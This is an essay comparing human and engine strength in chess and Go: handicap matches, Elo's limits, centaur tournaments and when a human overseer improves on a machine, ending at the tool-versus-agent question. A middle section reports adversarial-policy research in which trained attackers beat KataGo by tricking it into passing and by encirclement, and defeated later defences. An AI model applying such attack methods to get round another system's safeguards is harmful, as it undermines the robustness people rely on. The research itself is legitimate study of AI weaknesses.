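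People do much better when they have more time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former American champion who had advised IBM during the 1997 match against Kasparov, played eight games against Leela at knight odds, with an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin was rated 2,473, and Leela was to move almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to an account by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, a stronger player who was then the world number two, lost 8½–½ to Leela at knight odds in blitz.

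Benjamin's match was close, however. He won the first two games, and after the first day the organisers let Leela examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000. From then on the engine scored more points than he did, though Kaufman says this could be a coincidence.

The engine's training also matters. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara easily beat an ordinary Leela network that was missing a knight. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost at the same handicap to a network that the volunteers had trained specially for odds games. The two results differ by some 280 rating points. Kaufman explains that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The odds networks are good at keeping pieces on the board and the position complicated.

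| Player | Date | Handicap for Leela | Player's time | Player's score | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | March 2024 | No knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 | 150 in his favour |
| Liang | December 2024 | No knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ | 130 against him |
| Benjamin | January 2025 | No knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4½–3½ | 40 in his favour |
| Caruana | January 2025 | No knight | 3 min + 2 s | ½–8½ | 490 against him |
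| Nakamura | May 2025 | No knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 | 340 against him |
| Nakamura | June 2025 | No rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ | 130 against him |
| Xiong | Early 2026 | No queen, against a missing knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 | 60 in his favour |

The last row comes from a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela took more than 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. After several more days Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, won the prize, though he too had lost more than he won on his first day. No one else who tried at this speed managed an even score. Draws were fairly easy to get because Leela usually accepted a repetition of moves when it was still far behind. A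 second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight and there is no added time, began on 21 March 2026.

A missing knight has no fixed value in rating points, so nobody can just add it to the 340. Its value depends on how well the human can use it, which depends on the time available. Kaufman guesses that tripling Nakamura's time would be worth about 200 points to him, and that the knight would then make the match roughly even. A knight was about enough for Benjamin in slow chess. In ordinary chess, Kaufman is "pretty sure" that Leela would beat any human every time, apart from perhaps one draw in many thousands of games. That would be a larger gap than the one between 2,840 and 3,600.

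### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In Go, the weaker player takes a handicap by starting with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in a three-game match against KataGo, a free program and one of the strongest available. He resigned the first game after 245 moves (이 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 17 July). He won the second by 4½ points and the third, on 21 July, by 11½ (권 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

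Some reports made this sound like a win on equal terms. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the two stones, and the article opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Korean coverage was more careful. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, but mentions the two-stone handicap in the same sentence.

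Shin's two-stone handicap put him about 18½ points ahead at the start of the third game, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

KataGo may also have played less aggressively than it can. It has a handicap mode, which its developers trained by having copies that search more play against copies that search less. In this mode it tends to play awkward moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, believes the organisers had turned down some of this mode's features and says they may turn them up for next year's match.

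Shin's result was still surprising. Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has since lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap. Morse says another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90 percent of casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had only a 10 percent chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three would be less than 3 percent. His own strength, his five hours and KataGo's settings may all have helped, but we can't tell from three games how much each contributed.

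Shin won by avoiding fights. In the first game he played too cautiously, felt he had to attack, and lost the fight that followed. In the second he chose a famously complicated opening sequence that fills a large part of the board, and he knew the right moves from studying KataGo. By Morse's count he gave back only 7 of his 18½ points in the third game, some of them deliberately, to keep the position simple. Morse doubts that Shin could hold KataGo with only the first move as an advantage, even though that move is worth about 7 points in an even game. Shin could trade points for safety because he was 18 points ahead, and a player who is barely ahead has too few points to do the same.

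Under these conditions, a two-stone handicap was roughly enough to make up the difference between the best human and KataGo. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. That would put the best human about three stones from perfect play, the same handicap that an old saying gives a top professional against God. Morse's figure is an informed guess, but KataGo is certainly not perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) matched it against a program that solves certain positions exactly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of the matches.

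### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Elo system ranks players on a single line, much as the linear model ranks minds. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of their games, B beats C in 60 percent of theirs, and C beats A in 60 percent of theirs, with no draws. If all pairs play equally often, each player wins 60 percent of games against one opponent and 40 percent against the other, so all three win half their games overall and get the same rating. The formula then wrongly predicts an even result for every pair, and more games will not correct it. The cycle is visible only in a table of results for each pair.

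Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of such a cycle. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind asked how common cycles are in games of skill. They studied nine games and compared the set of all strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for how many cycles there are among strategies of about the same strength. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows towards the peak because a near-perfect strategy leaves little to exploit, and towards the bottom because there are few ways to play as badly as possible.

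Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang found the same shape in human chess when they analysed more than a billion online games for *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2022). They also found that players have more trouble raising their ratings at levels where cycles are common. This makes sense, since an improvement that helps against one style may not help against another.

A single rating can also fail when there are no cycles. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the formula requires A to beat C about 69 percent of the time. If A actually beats C 90 percent of the time, the order of the players is clear, but no three ratings can reproduce all the results. Quentin Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel made this point in *On the Limitations of the Elo* (2023) and proposed giving each player two numbers, one for skill and one for consistency.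 This is another reason for caution about the 1.2 percent, because linking Carlsen to the best engine through a chain of weaker engines assumes that the gaps add up.

### Blind spots in superhuman play

A fortress in chess is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the stronger side has no way in. In an April 2025 game against Leela, Stockfish evaluated its position as practically certain to win. Leela gave up its queen on move 47 and closed the position. According to The Spectator's columnist, people can readily see what Stockfish missed, that its queen and rooks had nowhere to break through. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves and then sacrificed a rook, but the game was drawn after 132 moves.

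Such positions are hard for a searching program because of the horizon effect. The program finds a long series of safe moves, but its search ends before it can establish that nothing will ever change. A person can reason that all the entrances are closed, and so does not have to check every line.

Stockfish made this mistake, but Leela had foreseen the fortress. Stockfish still won the match, so the misjudgement did not make it the weaker player. Different engines can have different blind spots, and Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind used this in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They trained a group of AlphaZero players with different styles, which together solved twice as many hard puzzles as a single AlphaZero. The puzzles included blocked positions that engines had long misjudged. This approach reduced the problem, but in the April 2025 game a leading engine still misread a fortress.

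Human players can use closed positions against engines to a limited extent. In July 2025 Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, played 14 blitz games against Leela, which started each game a rook down. He lost nine and drew five, several of them by locking all the pawns together and then moving his king back and forth. Given that handicap, a draw was a good result for Leela, so those games do not show that its evaluations were wrong.

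Researchers found much worse weaknesses in Go programs. The KataGo project already knew of some, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists large fights and unusual shapes as two weaknesses of modern programs. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which the researchers blocked with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass. Their program then learned to win by capturing a large group of stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that it won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting.

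The website describes one of these wins move by move. The attacker opens so badly that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 percent by move 9. From move 20 the attacker builds a small group in one corner that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group and takes control of the centre. At move 74 the attacker starts using the group to encircle the KataGo stones around it, and closes the ring more than a hundred moves later. KataGo could still save itself for much of that time, but it doesn't detect the danger until too late.

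The attacking program beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the attacker, which is otherwise terrible at Go. If KataGo won 99 percent of its games against amateurs, amateurs won 99 percent of theirs against the attacker, and the three played each other equally often, their ratings would be within about ten points of each other. If the attacker played only KataGo, its rating would be more than 600 points higher than KataGo's. Neither rating would show how well the attacker plays Go.

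This need not contradict the picture of the spinning top, in which cycles disappear near the peak, because a program can be far stronger than any human in normal positions and still be far from the peak in strange ones. KataGo learned from games against itself, in which building such rings was rarely useful.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a handicap or computer help during play. So Shin was not the first human to defeat KataGo, even if we ignore the two stones. But Morse says the attack played no part in Shin's wins.

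KataGo's developers responded quickly, and in December 2022 they began training it on hand-written positions based on the attack. The researchers then trained new attackers against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. One used a refined form of the encirclement. Another, which made KataGo give away two stones for no apparent reason, won 91 percent of games in which KataGo examined 512 positions a move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues also tested two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

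According to Morse, the well-known encirclement no longer worked against KataGo by August 2026. He thinks that many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand, and that developers can train each one away once somebody finds it. He also reports that Shin sometimes rejects KataGo's recommended move as an error. Morse's opinion is well informed, but a better test would be to train a new attacker against the 2026 network, since newly trained attackers beat the earlier repairs. In both chess and Go, training on known failures removes them but doesn't show how many others remain.

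### Language models at chess

General language models have been much weaker at chess than engines. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions, held a tournament in which eight of them played without help from engines. One model, Kimi K2, lost all four of its games in the first round because it couldn't produce legal moves. In the final, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that Grok played at about 800 and o3 at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 would score about one point in 12,600 games against Carlsen.

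Chess skill did not rise steadily with general ability either. In 2023, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had a chess rating of about 1,750 when continuing a written list of moves, though it made an illegal move in about one game in six. OpenAI's early chat models were worse at this task but better at most others. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2025 and may play much better, so these results don't establish a limit on what a general model can do.

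In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on ten million games that Stockfish had annotated. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people without looking ahead, so the type of network was not what held general language models back at chess. The DeepMind model was small by the standards of language models, and it could only play chess. Developers of general models have had little reason to spend so much training on one game.

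A single rating may capture even less once a model can use other programs. In March 2026 Lee Sedol asked an AI agent from the South Korean company Enhans, in ordinary language, to make him a Go program. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the agent took about twenty minutes. Lee played a few moves against the program and said it felt stronger than AlphaGo. The agent probably built on an existing network, since twenty minutes is hardly enough to train a strong one from scratch. A rating of the agent's own play would therefore be a poor guide to how well it could do at Go, which depends on whether the rules let it use an engine.

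## Do humans and machines together still beat machines alone?

In Advanced Chess, which Kasparov proposed after his matches with Deep Blue, two people play each other and each consults a computer before deciding on a move. Kasparov hoped that combining "the best of man and machine" would produce better chess than anyone had seen before. In the first match, at León in June 1998, he and Topalov each had an hour per game and used the same program, Fritz 5. In the third and fourth games only, they could also search a large database of past games.

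After that match ended 3–3, Kasparov said that in Advanced Chess "it's all over once someone gets a won position". A player with a computer rarely lets a win slip, as players on their own often do. In a passage the Hannah Arendt Center quotes, he adds that creativity mattered even more than usual, because the computers did the calculating and left the players free to plan. Viswanathan Anand won the León event in each of the next three years, and Kramnik beat him in 2002.

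No engine played alone at León, but engines could enter the freestyle tournaments that followed.

### Two amateurs and three computers

Freestyle chess allows nearly any outside help. An entrant may be a person, an engine or a team of both, and may telephone a grandmaster for advice. Players use the word "centaur" for a person who works with an engine.

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, the amateurs who won the 2005 tournament on Playchess.com, had American ratings of 1,685 and about 1,400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a partner rated over 2,600. Some grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points above the two amateurs. By the Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 317 games.

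The two men explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the engines' shared recommendations. Each then explored different lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared different engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position, and they believed they could overcome the horizon effect. A person can do this by playing a line forward on the screen, so that the engine starts its next search from a later position.

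Their preparation also mattered. In the third game of the final they steered Dobrov into an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games against engines. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game. By then they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds. At move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved their queen instead, judging that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan. They went on to win.

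This is good evidence for part of Kasparov's conclusion, that a better process can make up for weaker players, because Dobrov's side had computers too and understood chess far better. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes further evidence from a 2022 study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, which found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs.

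The tournament is weaker evidence that people improve on engines. The powerful Hydra machines went out before the quarter-finals, and a grandmaster with a lesser machine "completely outclassed" the last engine running without human intervention, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. But Cramton and Stephen had three computers, several engines and their own opening repertoire. Some of their advantage may have come from comparing several engines, which a program could do without them. A cleaner test would give a human team and an automatic system the same computers, engines and openings.

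ChessBase's *Fall of the favourites in PAL/CSS Freestyle* reports that Cramton and Stephen tried many times to repeat their success but failed. It describes a strong player with an engine as the ideal team.

### Engines catch up

Engines playing alone did much better in the second tournament, in spring 2006. One entrant, Vigi Varkey, let the engine Rybka play without interfering and won the main round with 7½ points out of 8. Four of the eight finalists were engines alone. Zor-Champ, a team built around Hydra, won the final. The team of Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, came second, and Rybka playing unassisted came third, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

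Time limits had a lot to do with this. Players had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move in the second tournament, and people lost time entering moves, comparing engines and talking to each other. ChessBase's preview of the third tournament, *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006), describes the danger of permanent time trouble for a Czech team with four players and six computers. The organisers then went back to an hour plus 15 seconds a move, specifically to help the human side. In the third tournament, three Rybka engines playing alone failed to get through the tie-breaks for the final, as Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in these events, reports in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*.

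Engines did well again in June 2007, when a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final, which Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the openings (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Human-machine teams won all eight tournaments in the series, which ended in 2008, though engines alone had won some preliminary stages.

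*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge the moves rather than the results in all eight tournaments, and compares them with games between engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Many of the engine games had longer time limits, which favoured the engines, and some of the freestyle entrants were engines playing alone. The analysis therefore suggests that the two sides were close, but it can't show how much the people contributed.

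The most useful figures come from a tournament described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Thirty invited entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines alone, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, for a score of 53½–42½.

That score implies a lead of about 40 rating points, but centaurs had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. At those rates, they would have scored about 54 percent if they had played each color equally often, which implies a lead of about 30 points. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would still occur about one time in ten. The hardware also differed. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine on very powerful computers. Playing alone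 against centaurs, it won four games, lost four and drew 22. Centaurs scored 58 percent in the remaining games.

Nickel lists ways a person could still contribute, such as deciding how long to think, exploiting an opponent's known weaknesses, or choosing between moves that the engine rates as equal. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, about the player who finished second, describes how he prepared an opening against an entrant whose engine played automatically, because its moves were predictable. But people also used up time, made mistakes operating the programs, and interrupted analysis that would have found a better move.

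In one of Nickel's examples, Erdogan Günes trusted his engines too much. Playing Black, he had a queen check that would have won, but the engines rated it as a draw and he traded pieces instead, which soon left the game level. The winning line involved giving up a rook, which paid off only about ten moves later. In Nickel's tests, Houdini 4, running without human input, took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and even then by a tiny margin. But when the testers entered the first few moves of the line, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A person who suspected that the attack was worth pursuing could have shortened the engine's search considerably.

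That summer, two American grandmasters tried to beat a stronger engine with help from a weaker one. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Daniel Naroditsky describes his plan to play four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3,290, using the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3,050. He scored half a point. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Nakamura then played two games with an old version of Rybka and also scored half a point. He lost the second game in 147 moves, after relying on Rybka's analysis for a pawn advance on move 115 that weakened his own king.

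An engine rated 240 points below its opponent should score about 1.2 points in six games. The two grandmasters using Rybka scored one point between them, which gives no sign that either closed the gap between the engines. Six games are too few to measure a small contribution, however, and conditions were unequal. Stockfish ran on a faster computer than Nakamura's Rybka, but it had no opening book or endgame tables.

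In 2017 the engine Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle chess tournament. The best centaur, a team of a human and an engine, came third.

| Event | Engines playing alone | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| First tournament, 2005 | None reached the final | Two amateurs with three computers |
| Second tournament, 2006 | First in the main round, third in the final | Team with Hydra |
| Sixth tournament, 2007 | First in the qualifying stage, sixth in the final | Team with Rybka |
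| Freestyle Battle, 2014 | 42½ out of 96 against centaurs after 18 rounds | Anson Williams and helpers |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | First | The engine Zor |

Kasparov told a hackers' conference in Las Vegas in July 2017 that "a human-machine team always dominated a single supercomputer". Tom's Guide's *Chess Champ Kasparov Not Worried About Robot Takeover* places the remark after his account of events a few years after the Deep Blue match, when players with less powerful machines took on supercomputers and usually won. "Usually" is about right for those years, but "always" was wrong by March 2006, when Varkey's engine won the main round. A team's lead of 30 or 40 points in 2014 was also too small to call domination.

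He had also made the claim about the present in April 2017, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the single strongest program. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov replied, in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). When Cowen pressed him about a match against Rybka Cluster, a version of Rybka that ran on many computers, he said he would probably bet on a good operator with two or three machines. But Rybka had stopped being the dominant program in about 2010, so even a win over it would not have settled the question for 2017. Kasparov's confidence seems to rest mainly on the tournaments of the previous decade.

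### When does a person add value?

Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. A person checks them all, fixes half of the errors and spoils 5 percent of the correct choices. On average, the person fixes 5 decisions and spoils 4.5, so the team does slightly better than the machine alone. If the machine gets only one decision wrong, the same person fixes 0.5 and spoils about 5, so the team makes more than five errors, compared with the machine's one.

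| Machine's errors in 100 | Errors fixed | Correct choices spoiled | Team's errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 5.45 |

In general, let e be the machine's error rate, f the share of its errors that the person fixes, and s the share of its correct choices that the person spoils. The person helps if:

e × f > (1 − e) × s

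The two sides are equal when e = s/(s + f). With the numbers above, that is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. A machine can therefore overtake the team without the person getting worse.

Getting better at finding errors doesn't solve the problem. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, a person who fixed every error but still spoiled 5 percent of its correct choices would gain one decision in every 100 and lose nearly five. The person in the example, who fixes half the errors, would have to spoil fewer than about one correct choice in 200 to improve on the machine. This helps explain why Kasparov prefers a nurse who adds little to an AI system's reading of a scan to a professor who keeps challenging it.

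The calculation treats all decisions as equally important, which they seldom are. If each error the person fixed mattered ten times as much as each good choice they spoiled, the benefit and harm would roughly balance at an error rate of 1 percent. In chess, many human changes do no harm because two different moves may both keep a position drawn.

A person can also choose to overrule the machine only when there is a specific reason to distrust it. Someone who overrules Stockfish only in completely blocked positions, where it may not recognise a fortress, will spoil very few good moves. This requires knowing where the machine goes wrong, and that knowledge goes out of date when developers fix the weakness. Cramton and Stephen's study of their engines' habits was very useful in 2005, but much less of it would have applied to the engines of 2017.

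### Experiments on teams

Most studies of human-machine teams look at tasks other than chess. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The latter gap was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

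This fits the calculation above, since a better machine leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct choices to spoil. The type of task mattered too. Combinations tended to do worse than their better member alone at making decisions. The results were more promising for creating content, such as text or images, although far fewer experiments had studied this. The average also includes teams that worked together badly, so it doesn't show that every team must do worse than its better member. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much stronger since then, so the cases where the AI is better are now more relevant.

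Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, which appeared shortly afterwards, was on chess itself. Maia, a program that had learned from human games to choose the moves people would choose, stood in for the human player. It plays at a rating of about 1,900. Its partner was a version of Leela that did not search ahead. The team played any move the two programs agreed on, and a third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed. The team played against a version of Stockfish.

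In the first trial, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Over 1,000 games against Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40 percent and Leela alone 35 percent, and choosing between them at random gave a result in between. With a much stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored up to 50 percent. That manager would have scored 94 percent playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think its knowledge hurt its choices for the team. A strong engine may choose a move that is excellent if a strong engine plays the rest of the game, but Maia or Leela may not find the moves to follow it up.

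A different manager did better. It started with no knowledge of chess, saw the position but not the two suggested moves, and learned from game results which partner to trust. The team scored 54 percent with this manager, which puts it about 100 rating points above Maia alone. The manager still seems to have learned some chess, because its network gave more weight to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that an operator needs some knowledge of the game, though not more than the partners have. This fits Kasparov's remark to Cowen that a great operator need not be a very strong player, and that he himself was not a good operator.

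Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same version of Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponents to match. At the smallest gap in strength between the partners, both managers still did better than Leela alone, but by less than before. At the two larger gaps, neither did. Maia, the weaker partner, could help in only a few important positions, and the managers could not identify them.

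Shoresh and Loewenstein tested an idealised manager, which they call an oracle, that tried both partners' moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. With equal partners it raised the score to 80 percent, and the gains were still large when Leela was far stronger than Maia. They take this as evidence of great potential in human-machine teams. But an oracle that knows how the opponent will reply could profit from any two different suggestions, including those of two engines. To show that Maia's human style matters, they would need to replace Maia with a second engine of the same strength and compare the results.

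The learned manager's choices followed no simple rule. In the early 1980s, tests by Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional judgement, especially about pawns. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar differences in features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, but each feature alone explained little of the manager's choices. A weighted sum of the features also failed, because it chose the same partner every time. A complicated combination worked, but less well than the original manager. Advice to trust the person on strategy and the machine on tactics would therefore have been of little use to this team.

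### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, so they rarely face the time trouble that hurt centaurs in freestyle events. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) also allows engines. If people can add anything to an engine's play, they have the best chance of doing so here.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards reports that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, while Edwards won the thirty-second with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Players now have engines on powerful home computers, databases of millions of games, and tables that give the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer.

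Players' current estimates of the draw rate are as extreme. In November 2025, members of a computer-chess forum discussed a new ICCF tournament in a thread titled *ICCF tries to value draws*. Its games start from unbalanced openings, like those that organisers choose for engine matches. One participant was pleased to be in an event where "99% of the games will not be draws", and another forum member said that all the games would otherwise be drawn. These are players' remarks rather than official counts, but they agree with Edwards's account. By comparison, 67 percent of all games in the 2014 freestyle tournament, and about 73 percent of games between centaurs, ended in draws.

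So many draws make it hard to see what anyone contributes. Both players in a correspondence game have engines, so the results never compare a team with an engine alone. They do show that a better operator can rarely turn that extra skill into a win. If an engine already avoids losing from the normal starting position, a person who slightly improves its moves will still get a draw. Starting from an unbalanced position makes wins possible, but many may come from the opening the organisers chose rather than from anything the players did.

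Edwards was still winning games through research not long ago. In one, a leading opening book recommended castling, and engines of the time rated the resulting position as good for White, who was a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached a different ending, which he won. In a 2017 game, he played a new move that he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed". It seemed to lose a piece, and engines that had not searched far ahead rated it poorly. A month later, Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

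Edwards thinks that the newer engines, which use neural networks, have removed most such chances. He sees the main hope for people in slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure, where a plan may take more moves than an engine's search can cover. He tried this in the world championship final against Sergey Osipov, with a plan that needed Black to push a pawn three times. Forcing the first push took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could also force the second, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

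Edwards may have understood that position better than any engine, but we can't tell from a draw. Other correspondence players say that human guidance is still essential in the opening, when the board is full and an engine's search ends before the consequences of a move appear. To test this, the ICCF could enter engines running unattended, with the same time and hardware as the other players. If the engines scored as well as the people, it would mean that human guidance has little effect on results.

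### Engines in preparation and training

Professional players cannot use engines during ordinary games, but they rely on them to prepare. Kasparov was early to prepare with a computer. In 1987, two years after he became champion, he used a version of the ChessBase database to study his next opponent's past games, according to The New Atlantis. At that stage, the computer was mainly a fast way to store and find records.

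Players later began learning from engines as well. In a 2010 essay that Wei quotes in *The geek shall inherit the earth*, Kasparov explains that a child with a chess program has a top-level opponent at home, so countries with few coaches can now produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and nobody broke his record until 1991. By 2010 players had broken the record twenty more times, and Sergey Karjakin had lowered it to twelve. Kasparov also credits chess databases, which let young players absorb in a few years the patterns and openings that used to take much longer.

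To prepare for a game, a player picks an opening the opponent is likely to allow and has an engine analyse the positions that can follow. The player memorises the best replies and looks for moves the opponent may not have studied. The player may reject the engine's first choice. If the engine rates two moves as equal but one forces the opponent to find five difficult replies in a row, that move is the better choice against a human.

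Chess engines rate a move by assuming that both sides will play perfectly, so they don't account for how hard the next decision will be for a nervous opponent. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* describes younger grandmasters who take advantage of this. A person can add something even though the engine is far stronger, because the player is trying to beat a particular opponent on a particular day.

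In this role, the engine is literally a tool. It analyses the position it is given, and the player decides what the analysis is for, which lines to learn and what to play. The player uses the engine because it is stronger, and a stronger engine makes the preparation more valuable. The value-added calculation doesn't apply in the same way, because the player is trying to do better than they would without the preparation, not to improve on the engine's results.

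Players also complain that preparation makes chess a test of memory. According to TechSpot, Carlsen has turned towards faster games, in which people make more errors and preparation counts for less. He also promotes a form of chess called freestyle, which is unrelated to the centaur contests of the same name. The organisers shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game, so the lines players have memorised from their engines are largely useless.

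## What separates a tool from an agent, and which are today's systems?

A chess engine that helps a grandmaster prepare is a tool, and its goal, checkmate, exists only inside a game that a person decides to play. But the engine finds the moves itself, which people associate with agents, and often the player could not have found them.

Calling a machine a "tool" can mean several things. It can mean that the machine doesn't work out for itself how to reach a goal. It can mean that the machine doesn't act in the world. A program that only recommends a flight is a tool in this sense, but one that buys the ticket is not. It can mean that the machine doesn't keep working towards a goal for hours or months, using what happened earlier. Or it can mean that the machine has only the goals its user gave it. Other goals may come from the company that built it, or may arise in training without anyone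 choosing them.

| System | Chooses means | Acts in the world | Persists over time | Has goals its user did not give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine analysing a position | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same engine, set up to enter online tournaments for a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A video site's recommendation program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the site's |

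Strength at a task doesn't settle any of these. The same chess program, with the same rating, can analyse positions or enter tournaments. A program that plays like a beginner could enter tournaments too, and a thermostat acts around the clock though it can only regulate temperature. Goals that the user did not choose are not unusual either, since a video site is designed to keep people watching whether or not they meant to.

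An agent, as defined earlier, has to choose means, act and keep going, but it doesn't need goals of its own. A perfectly obedient system could still be an agent. When Kasparov says that machines remain tools, he is mostly denying that they have goals of their own. That could be true even of a system that is too risky to trust with unsupervised access to a bank account.

### Does a chess program want to win?

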